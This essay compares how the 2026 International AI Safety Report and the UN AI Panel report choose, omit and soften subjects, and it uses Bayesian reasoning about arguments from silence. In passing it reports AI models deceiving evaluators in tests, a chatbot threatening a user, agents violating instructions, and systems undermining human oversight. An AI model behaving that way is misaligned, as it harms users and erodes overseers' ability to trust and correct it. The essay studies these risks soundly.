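The evidence for this is mixed. The executive summary gives about as much space to present harms, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots linked to deaths, as to possible catastrophes. Whole sections cover human rights, culture and child safety. But the central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The critics are right that nobody has published the reasons for these priorities. Bengio said only that the members picked the most pressing themes that mattered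 for policy.

Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments filter the text of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as they do the IPCC's summaries. Governments have no such power, as the Panel had already stated. The critics have a stronger case about indirect influence. They note that the list of donors gives no amounts or conditions, and that the secretariat sits within a UN office that has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted that office to run the secretariat alone. The office now coordinates a team that includes staff from two other UN agencies.

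Critics also complain that the Panel warns against letting AI companies test their own products, yet relies on evidence from companies and organisations close to them. Their example is an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. This estimate comes from METR, an independent evaluator, rather than from a company testing its own products. The objection holds for many other claims, such as those in companies' technical reports.

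The critics propose that the Panel publish its methods, its threshold for consensus, members' interests and records of its deliberations. They also want the Panel to state its confidence in each finding, and donors to pay into a common fund. Most of these changes would have few drawbacks. Publishing the deliberations is harder to justify, because members might speak less freely if their governments or employers could read what they said. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents to protect itself from interference. A summary of the main disagreements that doesn't name members would give readers most of what they need.

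### Rules and briefs since July

The resolution left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare and approve reports. The Panel does not appear to have published any rules yet, so the best public account of how it handles dissent is Bengio's answer to the Assembly. The Panel's members could change that procedure before the 2027 report without asking governments.

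The Panel has already used its freedom to choose topics. In July it planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and possibly on fields such as space and financial markets. Its first brief was instead about the Hugging Face break-in, and a later one covered capacity-building. No government had to approve either subject. Oweke cautions that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

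## Which subjects are missing or softened in the AI reports, and why?

Most of the large gaps in the AI reports have a documented cause. Governments barred the UN Panel from military subjects, and the rules of both projects forbid policy recommendations. Bengio's team chose to drop bias, the environment, privacy and copyright from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Other gaps have no published explanation. For example, the UN Panel's report does not mention human extinction, and both 2026 reports omit the names of some states where readers might expect them.

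In the table, "section" means a subject has its own section, and "in passing" means it comes up under another heading.

| Subject | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Best-documented cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | No section | No section | Excluded, with a note | UN Panel: mandate. Safety Report: unknown |
| Bias | Section | In passing | Covered | 2026: choice of scope, partly left to the UN Panel |
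| Environment | Section | Energy only, as a limit on growth | Covered, with gaps in the evidence | Same as for bias |
| Privacy | Section | In passing | Covered | Same as for bias |
| Copyright | Section | In passing | Two brief mentions | 2026: choice of scope. UN Panel: unknown |
| Concentration of power | Section on market concentration | In passing | Covered | Probably choice of scope |
| Loss of control | Section | Section | Covered | No gap |
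| Human extinction | Mentioned | Mentioned, but not in the executive summary | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Probability of losing control | None | None | None | 2026: no agreement. UN Panel: unknown |
| Moral status of AI systems | No section | Set aside in a note | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Policy advice | None, by rule | None, with some hints | None, with more hints | Rules and mandate |

### What the 2026 edition dropped

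The Bletchley mandate did not require Bengio's team to narrow the report. The Bletchley Declaration stressed risks at the frontier of AI but also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The report's 2025 edition had covered bias and privacy under the same mandate.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the change. They wanted to complement the UN Panel, and they think a careful assessment is most useful where the science is thinnest, because policymakers find decisions hardest there. Bengio adds that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" but doesn't say with whom, so it is unclear whether any government asked for the change or opposed it.

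The footnote announcing the change lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright only as examples. The 2025 edition also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, but the 2026 table of contents has no counterpart to either.

Traces of all four subjects remain in the 2026 text, but no longer as risks in their own right:

- **Bias** comes up as a weakness in performance. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.
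- **The environment** comes up as a question of supply. The largest training runs in 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and the team asks whether a shortage of electricity could slow AI down, not what generating it would do to the climate.
- **Privacy** comes up in an example of unreliable software, an AI agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool.
- **Copyright** comes up in a passage on secrecy, because companies that hide their training data may also be hiding their use of protected works.

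Leaving subjects to the UN Panel was risky because Bengio's team could not know what the Panel would cover. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in the same month that the 2026 edition came out.

In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did take up three of the four subjects. It treats bias as a threat to the right to non-discrimination, and data collection and surveillance as threats to privacy. On the environment, it covers energy, water, greenhouse gas emissions, critical minerals and electronic waste, but warns that nobody measures these in a standard way across the life of an AI system.

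Copyright nearly disappeared from the two assessments. One had dropped the subject, and the Panel mentions it only twice, once as a legal question that countries should clarify to attract investment and once in a list of legal frameworks that may need further study. The Panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but doesn't explain why copyright was not among them.

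### Limits set by mandates and rules

The UN Panel had to leave out military AI. No published rule bars the Safety Report from covering it, yet the 2026 edition has no section on the subject and its statement of scope does not explain why. The report's focus on general-purpose AI could explain why it omits weapons that run on specialised software, but not why it omits armies' use of general-purpose models.

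The two reports also describe attackers differently. Bengio and colleagues write about hackers linked to states, and note that information about states' use of AI in biological and chemical weapons is often classified. The Panel writes about criminals, "bad actors" and private actors. Its mandate probably explains much of this difference, since government hacking can easily be a military activity.

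The ban on policy advice has had less effect. In the 2026 Safety Report, each section on a risk ends with a passage on "challenges for policymakers", which mostly describes trade-offs. The section on cyberattacks goes a little further and tells policymakers to encourage rapid response, support open research that strengthens defence, and limit the spread of offensive tools.

The Panel goes further, calling a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". It also argues that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care, and would leave adults unprotected. This is an argument against a particular law, even if it isn't called a recommendation. The ban on recommendations therefore affects how the experts phrase their policy views more than whether they express them.

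### Concentration of power

India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that the edition reviews AI's wider impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". The report has sections on the first two but none on concentration of power.

The subject does come up in places. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model could spread to every product built on it, and that AI may shift income from workers to shareholders. They also describe how tampering with a model during its development might give a small group covert influence over a very capable system. In these passages they discuss separate mechanisms, without assessing more generally whether AI could help a company or government escape democratic control.

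The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers this more directly. It reports that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that the United States had 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. It concludes that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

The narrower scope probably explains the difference, because market concentration had its own section in 2025. But the footnote on dropped subjects doesn't list market concentration, and Vaishnaw evidently thought it was still included.

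### Loss of control and human extinction

All three reports discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. The 2026 Safety Report has a section of about eight pages on it. Near the start, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think humanity could be pushed aside or even die out. They then report the opposing view, that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

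The executive summary leaves this out. According to its paragraph on loss of control, current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas. The worst case is still in the report, but its placement softens it, because many readers will stop at the summary and see the reassurance without the worst case.

Summaries by third parties can soften the report further. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, summarised the 2026 edition for companies. Its paragraph on loss of control mentions that experts disagree about how likely it is, but not that some fear extinction.

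Bengio's team also narrowed the subject. The section on loss of control covers "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and a footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer events. The section on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind but treats effects on society as a whole as highly speculative.

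The UN Panel's report refers to "catastrophic outcomes" and "catastrophic harm" but never to extinction. It cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, so the Panel had a source for claims about extinction. Different leadership doesn't easily explain the omission either, because Bengio chaired one project and co-chaired the other. Nobody has published a reason, but some of the 40 members may have objected to the word, or the Panel may have found the evidence too thin. The Panel also had less room, with about 46 pages before the references compared with more than 150 in the Safety Report.

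The UN text is less reassuring about loss of control, however. The Panel left out the reassurance that current systems lack the capabilities for it, and wrote instead that the risk of losing control of systems "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act. AI agents improved quickly in the five months between the reports, which may explain some of this difference.

### Missing probabilities

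The 2026 Safety Report and the UN report do not estimate how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues explain that expert opinion "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

Disagreement does not rule out numerical estimates, though. Elsewhere, the same report describes a pilot study on whether AI could compress six years of AI progress into two. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%, while skilled general forecasters put it at 8%. A similar pair of estimates for loss of control would have shown readers how wide the disagreement is. The team may have thought such estimates too unreliable to print, but does not say so.

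The Panel handled extreme economic outcomes similarly. It describes a scenario in which AI automates nearly all work, output rises about tenfold and labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero, but it gives no probability for this. As a more ordinary benchmark, it cites a survey in which economists' median forecast was that US productivity would be growing by about 1.2% a year by 2030.

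### The moral status of AI systems

Neither 2026 report considers whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The Safety Report comes closest when it states, in a note beneath a table of dangerous capabilities such as deception, that its definitions make no assumptions about whether AI systems "are conscious, sentient, or experience subjective states". This is sensible, because a system can mislead people whether or not it feels anything. But the note covers only the definitions and does not explain why the report has no section on the subject.

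The subject also comes up indirectly when Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them "for ethical reasons". Here the report treats concern for AI systems as a possible threat to human control and does not discuss whether the concern is justified.

The question does not appear in the main text of the UN report, and the Panel does not list it among its evidence gaps. The reason for each omission is unknown.

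### Thin evidence and drafting deadlines

Bengio and colleagues give part of the reason the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is so thin. Researchers who test whether AI helps people make these weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban the weapons, so they usually test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some results also stay secret because publishing them could help an attacker. Some of the evidence is therefore missing because of legal limits that governments set for good reasons.

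Deadlines explain other differences. The 2026 Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By July the Panel could report a top score of 88%.

The change is just as clear in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help. The Panel could add that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software flaws, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The Panel had more to report than Bengio's team, so its stronger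 language on cyberattacks doesn't show that its members were bolder.

The Panel soon faced the same problem, because the Hugging Face break-in came too late for its report.

### States and companies without names

The Safety Report's section on cyberattacks refers to "state-sponsored attackers" and "threat groups associated with nation-states" without naming any state. It describes an intrusion in which, according to "one AI developer", a "threat actor" used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the work. The developer was Anthropic, which had publicly blamed the intrusion on a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

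Bengio's team could therefore have included both names. China had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel and Anthropic was among the reviewers, but no record shows that either asked for anonymity. The team may have thought the names irrelevant to what AI can do, or preferred not to repeat an accusation it could not check.

The report does not protect companies consistently. It names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o3 in examples of deceptive behaviour during tests, and a table on cybercrime quotes a source describing an attacker who "relied heavily on Claude". Elsewhere, the report quotes threats made to a user but attributes them only to "one leading general-purpose AI chatbot".

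The UN Panel's choice of names also reflects the diplomatic conventions of its publisher, the UN, which can enter the report without any government reviewing it. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, it places ASML in "Europe", TSMC in "East Asia" and NVIDIA in "the United States". TSMC is Taiwanese, and the UN does not treat Taiwan as a separate state. However, the Panel also used a region for ASML, which is Dutch, although naming the country would have caused no trouble. A map of the languages that AI serves includes notes on the status of Kashmir, the Falkland Islands and the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

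### The box on elections

The Panel's box on AI and elections describes three cases. In the first, callers used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to tell people not to vote in a primary election. The description matches the calls that imitated President Joe Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. In the second, a platform reportedly showed test accounts far more content supporting one presidential candidate than supporting a rival, though the platform disputes this. In the third, fake audio of an opposition politician spread shortly before a parliamentary election.

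The main text of the box names no country, politician or platform. After the second case, it says "This is the first time in history when presidential elections were annulled", but nothing before that sentence mentions an annulment. Only a footnote explains that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, and it calls the decision the first of its kind in European history, not in all history. Someone may have removed the country's name from an earlier draft and left the next sentence with nothing to refer to. Hurried writing could also explain the gap.

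The conclusion is also cautious. Some experts link the cases to AI-enabled interference, others disagree, each case "involves significant nuance", and together they "may point to a recurring pattern". Fifteen pages earlier, the Panel stated without qualification that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". The Panel's working groups drafted separately, so different people may have written the two passages, and nobody reconciled them.

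The Panel had no general rule against naming countries. It reports employment data from Denmark, a classroom experiment in Türkiye and health care projects in Rwanda and Kenya. It may have left Romania unnamed in the main text because, unlike those examples, the Romanian case raises doubts about whether an election was legitimate. The legal dispute over the case is another reason for care. The Panel has no Romanian member who could have protected the country, and governments had no formal chance to edit the text, so the cause is unknown. The main text still says that AI has played a part in elections, but readers cannot tell from it which elections or which platform the Panel means.

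### The list of open models

The Panel's box on open-source AI, which covers models that developers release for others to download and adapt, shows a different kind of change, a growing list of names. Its history begins with BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, then covers Llama, Gemma and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. It then lists Mistral in Europe, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russia, and projects in India, Japan, South Korea "and others".

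Most of these names are not needed to explain how open models developed. The list resembles the additions that delegates obtain at climate plenaries. Every country on the list has a member on the Panel, as does France, where Mistral is based.

That is weak evidence of bargaining, however, because no record shows who asked for any of the names. The members come from 37 countries, so many lists of leading AI developers would match the membership. Members may have added the models they knew best, or the drafters may have wanted to show that open models come from more than two countries. The 2026 Safety Report also lists language models from Switzerland, Canada, South Korea, France, China and the United States. But it gives them as examples of a technology, without mentioning their nationalities, whereas the Panel presents its models as regional contributions.

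The box is also more favorable to open models than the rest of the report. It begins by calling open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and praises its transparency. An earlier table separates models whose final weights are public from those whose developers also share components such as training data. Many of the models in the box are of the first kind, which outsiders can adapt but not reproduce, so the praise for transparency fits them less well.

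Whoever extended the list left the danger in the text. The box includes a warning that nobody can withdraw a model after its release, and the table lists developers' ability to prevent misuse of open models as "almost none".

### What the Panel stated plainly

The Panel states some of its most uncomfortable findings with hardly any hedging. Its executive summary states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. The Panel also writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

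The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, similarly states that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. This statement appears in the third chapter, while the Panel put its version in its executive summary, in simpler words.

These sentences may have been fairly easy to agree on. A member who wanted to remove the one about guarantees would have had to show that such a guarantee exists. That sentence also contains no accusation against any country and no date or probability for a disaster. Extinction and disputed elections are harder to agree on, because members can accept the same facts and still disagree about how likely an outcome is or who is to blame.

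### Too alarmed or too mild?

Critics disagree about which way the reports lean. Ciarán Seoighe thought the interim Safety Report too negative, and the group from Umeå University thought the UN Panel favoured catastrophic risks over everyday harms. But Maria Ressa considered the Panel's findings a minimum.

Seoighe's complaint still partly applies to the 2026 Safety Report, whose executive summary gives the benefits of AI one paragraph before turning to risks. The Panel did more to balance the two, calling the potential benefits "enormous" in the opening lines of its report and including a section on science, health, education and agriculture.

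The Umeå group's objection fits the 2026 Safety Report better than the UN report it was aimed at. Bengio's team wanted to concentrate on the least understood risks, so it removed the sections on bias and privacy, which cover harms people already experience, and kept the one on loss of control, which AI systems cannot yet cause. Anyone who reads only that edition will get a lopsided picture of the harm AI does today.

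Ressa criticized how strongly the Panel worded its claims, while the Umeå group objected to how it divided its attention. Both could be right, because a report can give catastrophic risks a large share of its pages and still describe them more mildly than many Panel members would.

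## What does silence on a subject tell a reader?

When a report does not mention a danger, readers can infer that the evidence for it is weak only if the report would probably have mentioned the danger had the evidence been strong. Readers can infer nothing about the evidence from the UN Panel's silence on military AI, because governments had ruled the subject out. They can infer a little from its silence on human extinction, because the mandate left the Panel free to discuss it.

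Readers can easily forget the subjects a report leaves out. At the launch of the Panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His statement is true at most for the subjects the Panel covered.

### When missing evidence counts

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from silence, or inference from absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that absence of evidence often is evidence of absence, despite the popular motto that it is not. For example, if a bear had visited his cabin, there would probably be tracks in the snow, so finding none makes a visit less likely, though it does not rule one out.

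H is the hypothesis that a bear came, and E is the presence of tracks. If tracks are more likely when a bear came than when none did, so that P(E|H) > P(E|¬H), then looking for tracks and finding none lowers the probability of H, though the inequality alone does not determine by how much.

Stephens describes two situations in which seeing no bear tracks is not evidence that there is no bear. In the first, the person has not looked outside. In the second, a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, so clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear. Similarly, an assessment may not mention a danger because researchers have not studied it or because a filter removed it from the report.

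A reader therefore needs to be able to say, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this position "epistemic coverage", and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the idea to explain when such reasoning is reliable.

Coverage varies greatly between fields. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) compares archaeologists, who often rely on missing evidence, with fossil hunters, who rarely can. Wallach measures the strength of the inference by how many times likelier an empty search is at an uninhabited site than at an inhabited one. This ratio is (1 − αq)/(1 − α), where α is the chance of detecting an object that is there and q is the chance that a stray object has ended up at an uninhabited site. With q at 10% and α at 80%, which is typical of a careful excavation, the ratio is 4.6. If α is only 10%, as it might be for a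 rare fossil, the ratio is 1.1, and finding nothing is almost no evidence of absence.

Written sources add further ways for information to get lost. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead sets out the philosopher Timothy McGrew's three questions about an event that a writer does not mention: whether the writer would have noticed it, whether he would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived. If the event starts with a 50% chance of having happened, and the probability of "yes" to each question is 90%, silence lowers that chance to 21%. With a probability of 67% for each, silence lowers it only to about 41%.

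Milstead applies this to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, since the later historian Eusebius never mentioned that he did. The argument relies on two writers, so information could be lost at six steps. Even if each step had a 60% chance of preserving it, Eusebius's silence would lower the probability that Papias knew these Gospels only from 50% to about 49%.

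An assessment report reviews other people's research, so a danger can appear in it only after researchers have noticed the danger, published a study and made it available to the report's authors. The authors then have to find the study, decide to include it and keep the passage through review. A failure at any of these six steps can leave the danger out of the report, but only the last three can leave out research that was already available. Silence is therefore better evidence that no such research was available than that the danger doesn't exist.

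### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks the evidence for some danger is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a report would mention strong evidence 90% of the time and weak evidence 30% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate how much a filter matters.

In a hypothetical case, 100 subjects have strong evidence and 100 have weak evidence. A report mentions 90 of the strong ones and 30 of the weak ones. Of the 80 subjects it leaves out, only 10 have strong evidence, so silence on a subject lowers the probability that its evidence is strong from 50% to 12.5%.

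If a filter also deletes half of all mentions, regardless of the evidence behind them, the report leaves out 140 subjects, 55 of which have strong evidence. Silence on a subject then lowers the probability that it has strong evidence only from 50% to 39%. If the mandate bars the subject, the report would be silent whatever the evidence, so the probability stays at 50%.

| Filter | Probability of strong evidence after silence | Probability of strong evidence after a mention |
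|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 75% |
| Deletes half of all mentions | 39% | 75% |
| Deletes half of well-supported mentions and five sixths of weak ones | 37% | 90% |
| Deletes five sixths of well-supported mentions and half of weak ones | 50% | 50% |
| Mandate bars the subject | 50% | No mentions |

A reader has to consider what a filter tends to remove as well as how much. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences, gives the example of a seller whose box may or may not contain a diamond. The seller cannot lie but can leave things out. Each statement is evidence, but the buyer also has to consider what the seller would have omitted.

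Commenters on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discuss a game show puzzle that illustrates a similar point. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the right one, the contestant should stay. The contestant sees the same empty door in all three cases and has to know the host's rule to interpret it.

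A second report's silence may add less evidence than it seems to. Neither 2026 AI report discusses the moral status of AI systems. On the invented figures with no filter, two independent silences would lower the probability of strong evidence from 50% to 2%. But the two reports are not independent, because Bengio helped to lead both projects. If the same cause kept the subject out of both, the second silence leaves the probability at 12.5%, where the first had put it.

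### When a surviving claim deserves more trust

If objections remove well-supported and weak claims at the same rate, they don't change how reliably a mention indicates strong evidence. In the example, 45 well-supported claims and 15 weak ones remain, so a mention still raises the probability of strong evidence to 75%. A mention deserves more trust only if objections remove weak claims at a higher rate. If they remove half of the well-supported claims and five sixths of the weak ones, 45 well-supported claims and 5 weak ones remain, and the probability rises to 90%.

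Objections are most likely to be a good test of a claim when the objectors know the subject, have a reason to challenge the claim and must argue from evidence that others can check. AI companies that review the Safety Report, for example, have both the motive and the data to dispute a statement that people can get around their safeguards. If the statement is still there after their review, they probably could not refute it. The inference is weaker if the writers overruled the companies or if no company tried to dispute the statement.

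Political objections can remove claims that the evidence supports. In 2014 governments cut emissions figures from the IPCC's mitigation summary because of how others might use them in treaty talks, although the full report supported them. Such objections favour claims that embarrass nobody, which may be no better supported than the ones removed.

Reviewers can weaken a sentence without removing it, so even a claim that deserves more trust may be milder than the evidence warrants. Suppose authors call a danger "serious" in 100 sentences where the evidence is strong and "possible" in 100 sentences where it is weak. Reviewers persuade them to change half of the "serious" sentences to "possible". The published report then has 50 "serious" sentences, all resting on strong evidence, and 150 "possible" sentences, a third of which also rest on strong evidence.

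If reviewers only ever weaken the wording, a strong statement that has been through review is good evidence, while a mild one is harder to interpret because its authors may have had more to say. But if reviewers sometimes strengthen the wording, a few of the "serious" sentences will rest on weak evidence too.

### Three gaps in the AI reports

The UN Panel's omission of military AI is the easiest gap to interpret. The mandate excluded the subject, so the Panel would have left it out whether the evidence was alarming or reassuring, and the omission gives a reader no reason to change their view. The exclusion covers only military uses, however, so a reader could still learn something if the Panel did not mention criminals using AI-guided drones.

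The 2026 Safety Report has no section on bias because Bengio's team narrowed its scope to concentrate on the most uncertain risks. Leaving a subject out therefore suggests, if anything, that they thought it was better understood, though they may also have judged it less urgent. The UN Panel's coverage of bias a few months later showed that the evidence had not weakened.

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not mention human extinction. This omission is harder to interpret, because the subject was within the Panel's mandate and nobody has explained why it was left out. McGrew's three questions help here. The Panel almost certainly noticed the subject, since it cites the Safety Report, which mentions it. The Panel's discussion of losing control of AI systems was also an obvious place to include it. But the report was short, and the United Nations (2026) presented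 it as initial work. Nobody outside the Panel knows whether a passage on extinction was cut from a draft. If the comprehensive report due in 2027 also leaves the subject out, that omission will be more informative.

The Panel's motives also matter. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 British participants read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the country richer, and the politician would have wanted to say yes, participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew this conclusion more strongly about the finance minister than about a junior politician, who might not know the answer, and more strongly when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal.

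The critics at Umeå University think that some of the Panel's best-known members are especially interested in catastrophic risks. If so, those members had a motive to mention extinction, and the Panel's silence suggests somewhat more strongly that the evidence for it was weak. But 40 people wrote the report, and a few reluctant members might have kept the word out, whereas a politician decides alone whether to answer a question.

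How much the silence counts therefore depends on a guess about how likely the Panel was to mention evidence of extinction risk. A reader who starts at even odds and accepts the earlier figures, a 90% chance of mentioning strong evidence and 30% for weak, ends up with a 12.5% probability that the evidence is strong. Another reader might think the Panel more cautious, with a 40% chance of mentioning strong evidence and 20% for weak, and end up at 43%. Wallach describes an argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens that evidence is less objective the more it depends on assumptions that different people assess differently. By that standard, the Panel's silence on extinction is poor evidence to use against someone who disagrees.

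Readers also have to weigh a report's silence on a subject against what other sources contain. The Panel's silence does not make the Safety Report's account of expert opinion on extinction less accurate.

### What to check, and in what order

Missing evidence can be useful even when nobody had a strong reason to expect it. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* uses a case from paleogeology to argue that missing evidence is valuable because it prompts scientists to investigate related assumptions. When a report omits a subject, the main assumption to investigate is that its authors would have mentioned it. The checks below start with the quickest, since any of them may settle the matter.

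1. Read the mandate. For the UN Panel, this means General Assembly resolution 79/325 and the Panel's own note on what the resolution excludes. If the mandate bars the subject, the silence carries no information about the evidence, and the reader can go straight to the research literature.

2. Read the scope note. The 2026 Safety Report has one on the page headed "About this Report". Its list of dropped subjects is incomplete, so a subject may be out of scope without appearing there.

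3. Look for a list of evidence gaps. If the subject is on it, the authors have stated that the evidence is thin, and there is no need to infer this from silence. Thin evidence does not make a danger small. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise left out faster ice flow because the authors could not calculate it.

4. Search the full text, including the footnotes, and try related words. The executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report does not mention extinction, but the section on loss of control does. Wallach warns archaeologists against a similar mistake, generalising from the places they have searched to those they have not. For many years, a lack of older traces at many sites supported the theory that people reached the Americas only about 13,500 years ago. Finds elsewhere have since strongly challenged it.

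5. Compare the drafts. Researchers have done this for IPCC summaries. For the AI reports, whose drafts are not public, earlier editions are the nearest substitute. If a subject had a section in the previous edition, the authors can hardly have been unaware of it.

6. Read the cited literature, along with other research that came out before the report's cut-off date. This takes the longest, but it is the only check that examines the evidence directly. Strong studies on the subject outweigh the report's silence. If a competent search finds none, the silence counts for more.

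Few officials have time for the last check, which is one reason governments commission assessments. A reader who stops before it should be less confident about what the gap means.

### Can a filter excuse any belief?

Anyone who finds a favourite claim missing from a report can say it was filtered out. This explanation is especially convenient for the AI reports, because outsiders have no drafts that could disprove it.

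But an indiscriminate filter cannot add support to a claim. At most, it removes a reason for doubt and returns the reader to the odds they started with. In the invented example, the probability rises no higher than 50%, even if the mandate bars the subject completely.

Silence can count in favour of a claim only if the filter removes well-supported claims sufficiently more often than weak ones. Even then, the effect may be small. If a filter deleted 90% of the well-supported mentions in the example and none of the weak ones, silence would raise the probability that the evidence is strong from 50% to 57%.

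Merely suspecting a filter changes even less. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody deleted half of all mentions and an 80% chance that nobody deleted anything, silence lowers the probability that strong evidence exists to 21%, compared with 12.5% for a reader who suspects nothing. If the 20% chance is instead that a hidden rule barred the subject altogether, the figure is 27%. In both cases, silence still makes strong evidence much less likely.

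Anyone who blames a silence on a filter should also have to show that a filter was at work. Wallach reports that archaeologists already expect this. When excavations did not find the biblical city of Ai or the walls of Jericho, some suggested that erosion or later human activity had removed every trace. Most scholars found this explanation unconvincing because it needed specific support. Similarly, before geologists conclude that some process removed missing rocks, they look for separate evidence that the rocks were once there.

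Evidence supports the claim that governments cut the 2014 emissions figures, because the figures appear in the draft and their supporting material is in the full report. No draft or witness shows that the UN report ever contained a warning about extinction, so the claim that somebody cut one is unsupported. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated could claim, with no better evidence, that the Panel deleted reassuring findings.

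## What can counting words in these reports show?

A word count can show how much a report discusses a subject compared with something else, such as an earlier draft, its own summary or the research it cites, but not why a subject gets little attention. Counts can also mislead, since a report may mention a danger less often than the previous edition only because the new one is shorter.

### How often the IPCC mentions each level of warming

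The best precedent is a climate study, *Betting on the best case* (2021), in which Jehn, Schneider and colleagues searched six IPCC reports for temperatures written in the form "X °C". The reports were the three main volumes of the fifth assessment and the special reports on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice. They calculated each temperature's share of the mentions and compared these shares with the probability of each level of warming, using estimates from Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's 2015 book *Climate Shock*.

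Those probabilities depend on how much carbon dioxide ends up in the air. The team chose concentrations of 550 parts per million (ppm), which the world would reach if governments carried out their announced policies, and 700 ppm, which many scenarios exceed by 2100. The level in 2021 was above 410 ppm.

| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two thirds | Just over 10% |
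| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C. The likeliest single outcome at 700 ppm, 3 °C, received less than 3%.

The mismatch was smaller at 550 ppm. According to Jehn and colleagues, mentions and probabilities overlap at around 450 ppm, or at 550 ppm if the count leaves out the special report on 1.5 °C. So if governments carried out their announced policies, much of the mismatch would come from that special report.

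The team also checked what the mentions of 5 °C to 10 °C referred to. The share that concerned a change in the global average temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C. The volume on impacts mentions 8 °C only three times, once about local warming in the Arctic and once about the temperature that suits salmon. Even the mentions that did concern the global average were mostly about warming since the last ice age or estimates of climate sensitivity. The reports therefore covered very high future warming even less than the raw count suggests.

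A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), extended the count to every IPCC assessment since 1990. It found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, while the fifth and sixth concentrated on lower temperatures. Only 14% of the mentions in the sixth assessment were of warming above 2 °C.

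This time the team checked a random sample of 60 mentions for each temperature. For temperatures up to 4 °C, about 70–90% of the mentions referred to a change in the global average, compared with 10–40% for higher temperatures. If a report mentions 2 °C and 5 °C 100 times each, and 80% of the 2 °C mentions and 25% of the 5 °C mentions are relevant, the corrected counts are 80 and 25.

### Research gap or government request?

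Jehn and colleagues took the results of their 2021 study as a sign that researchers neglect high warming. They called the study a starting point for discussion, because counting mentions does not measure how extensive or good the underlying research is.

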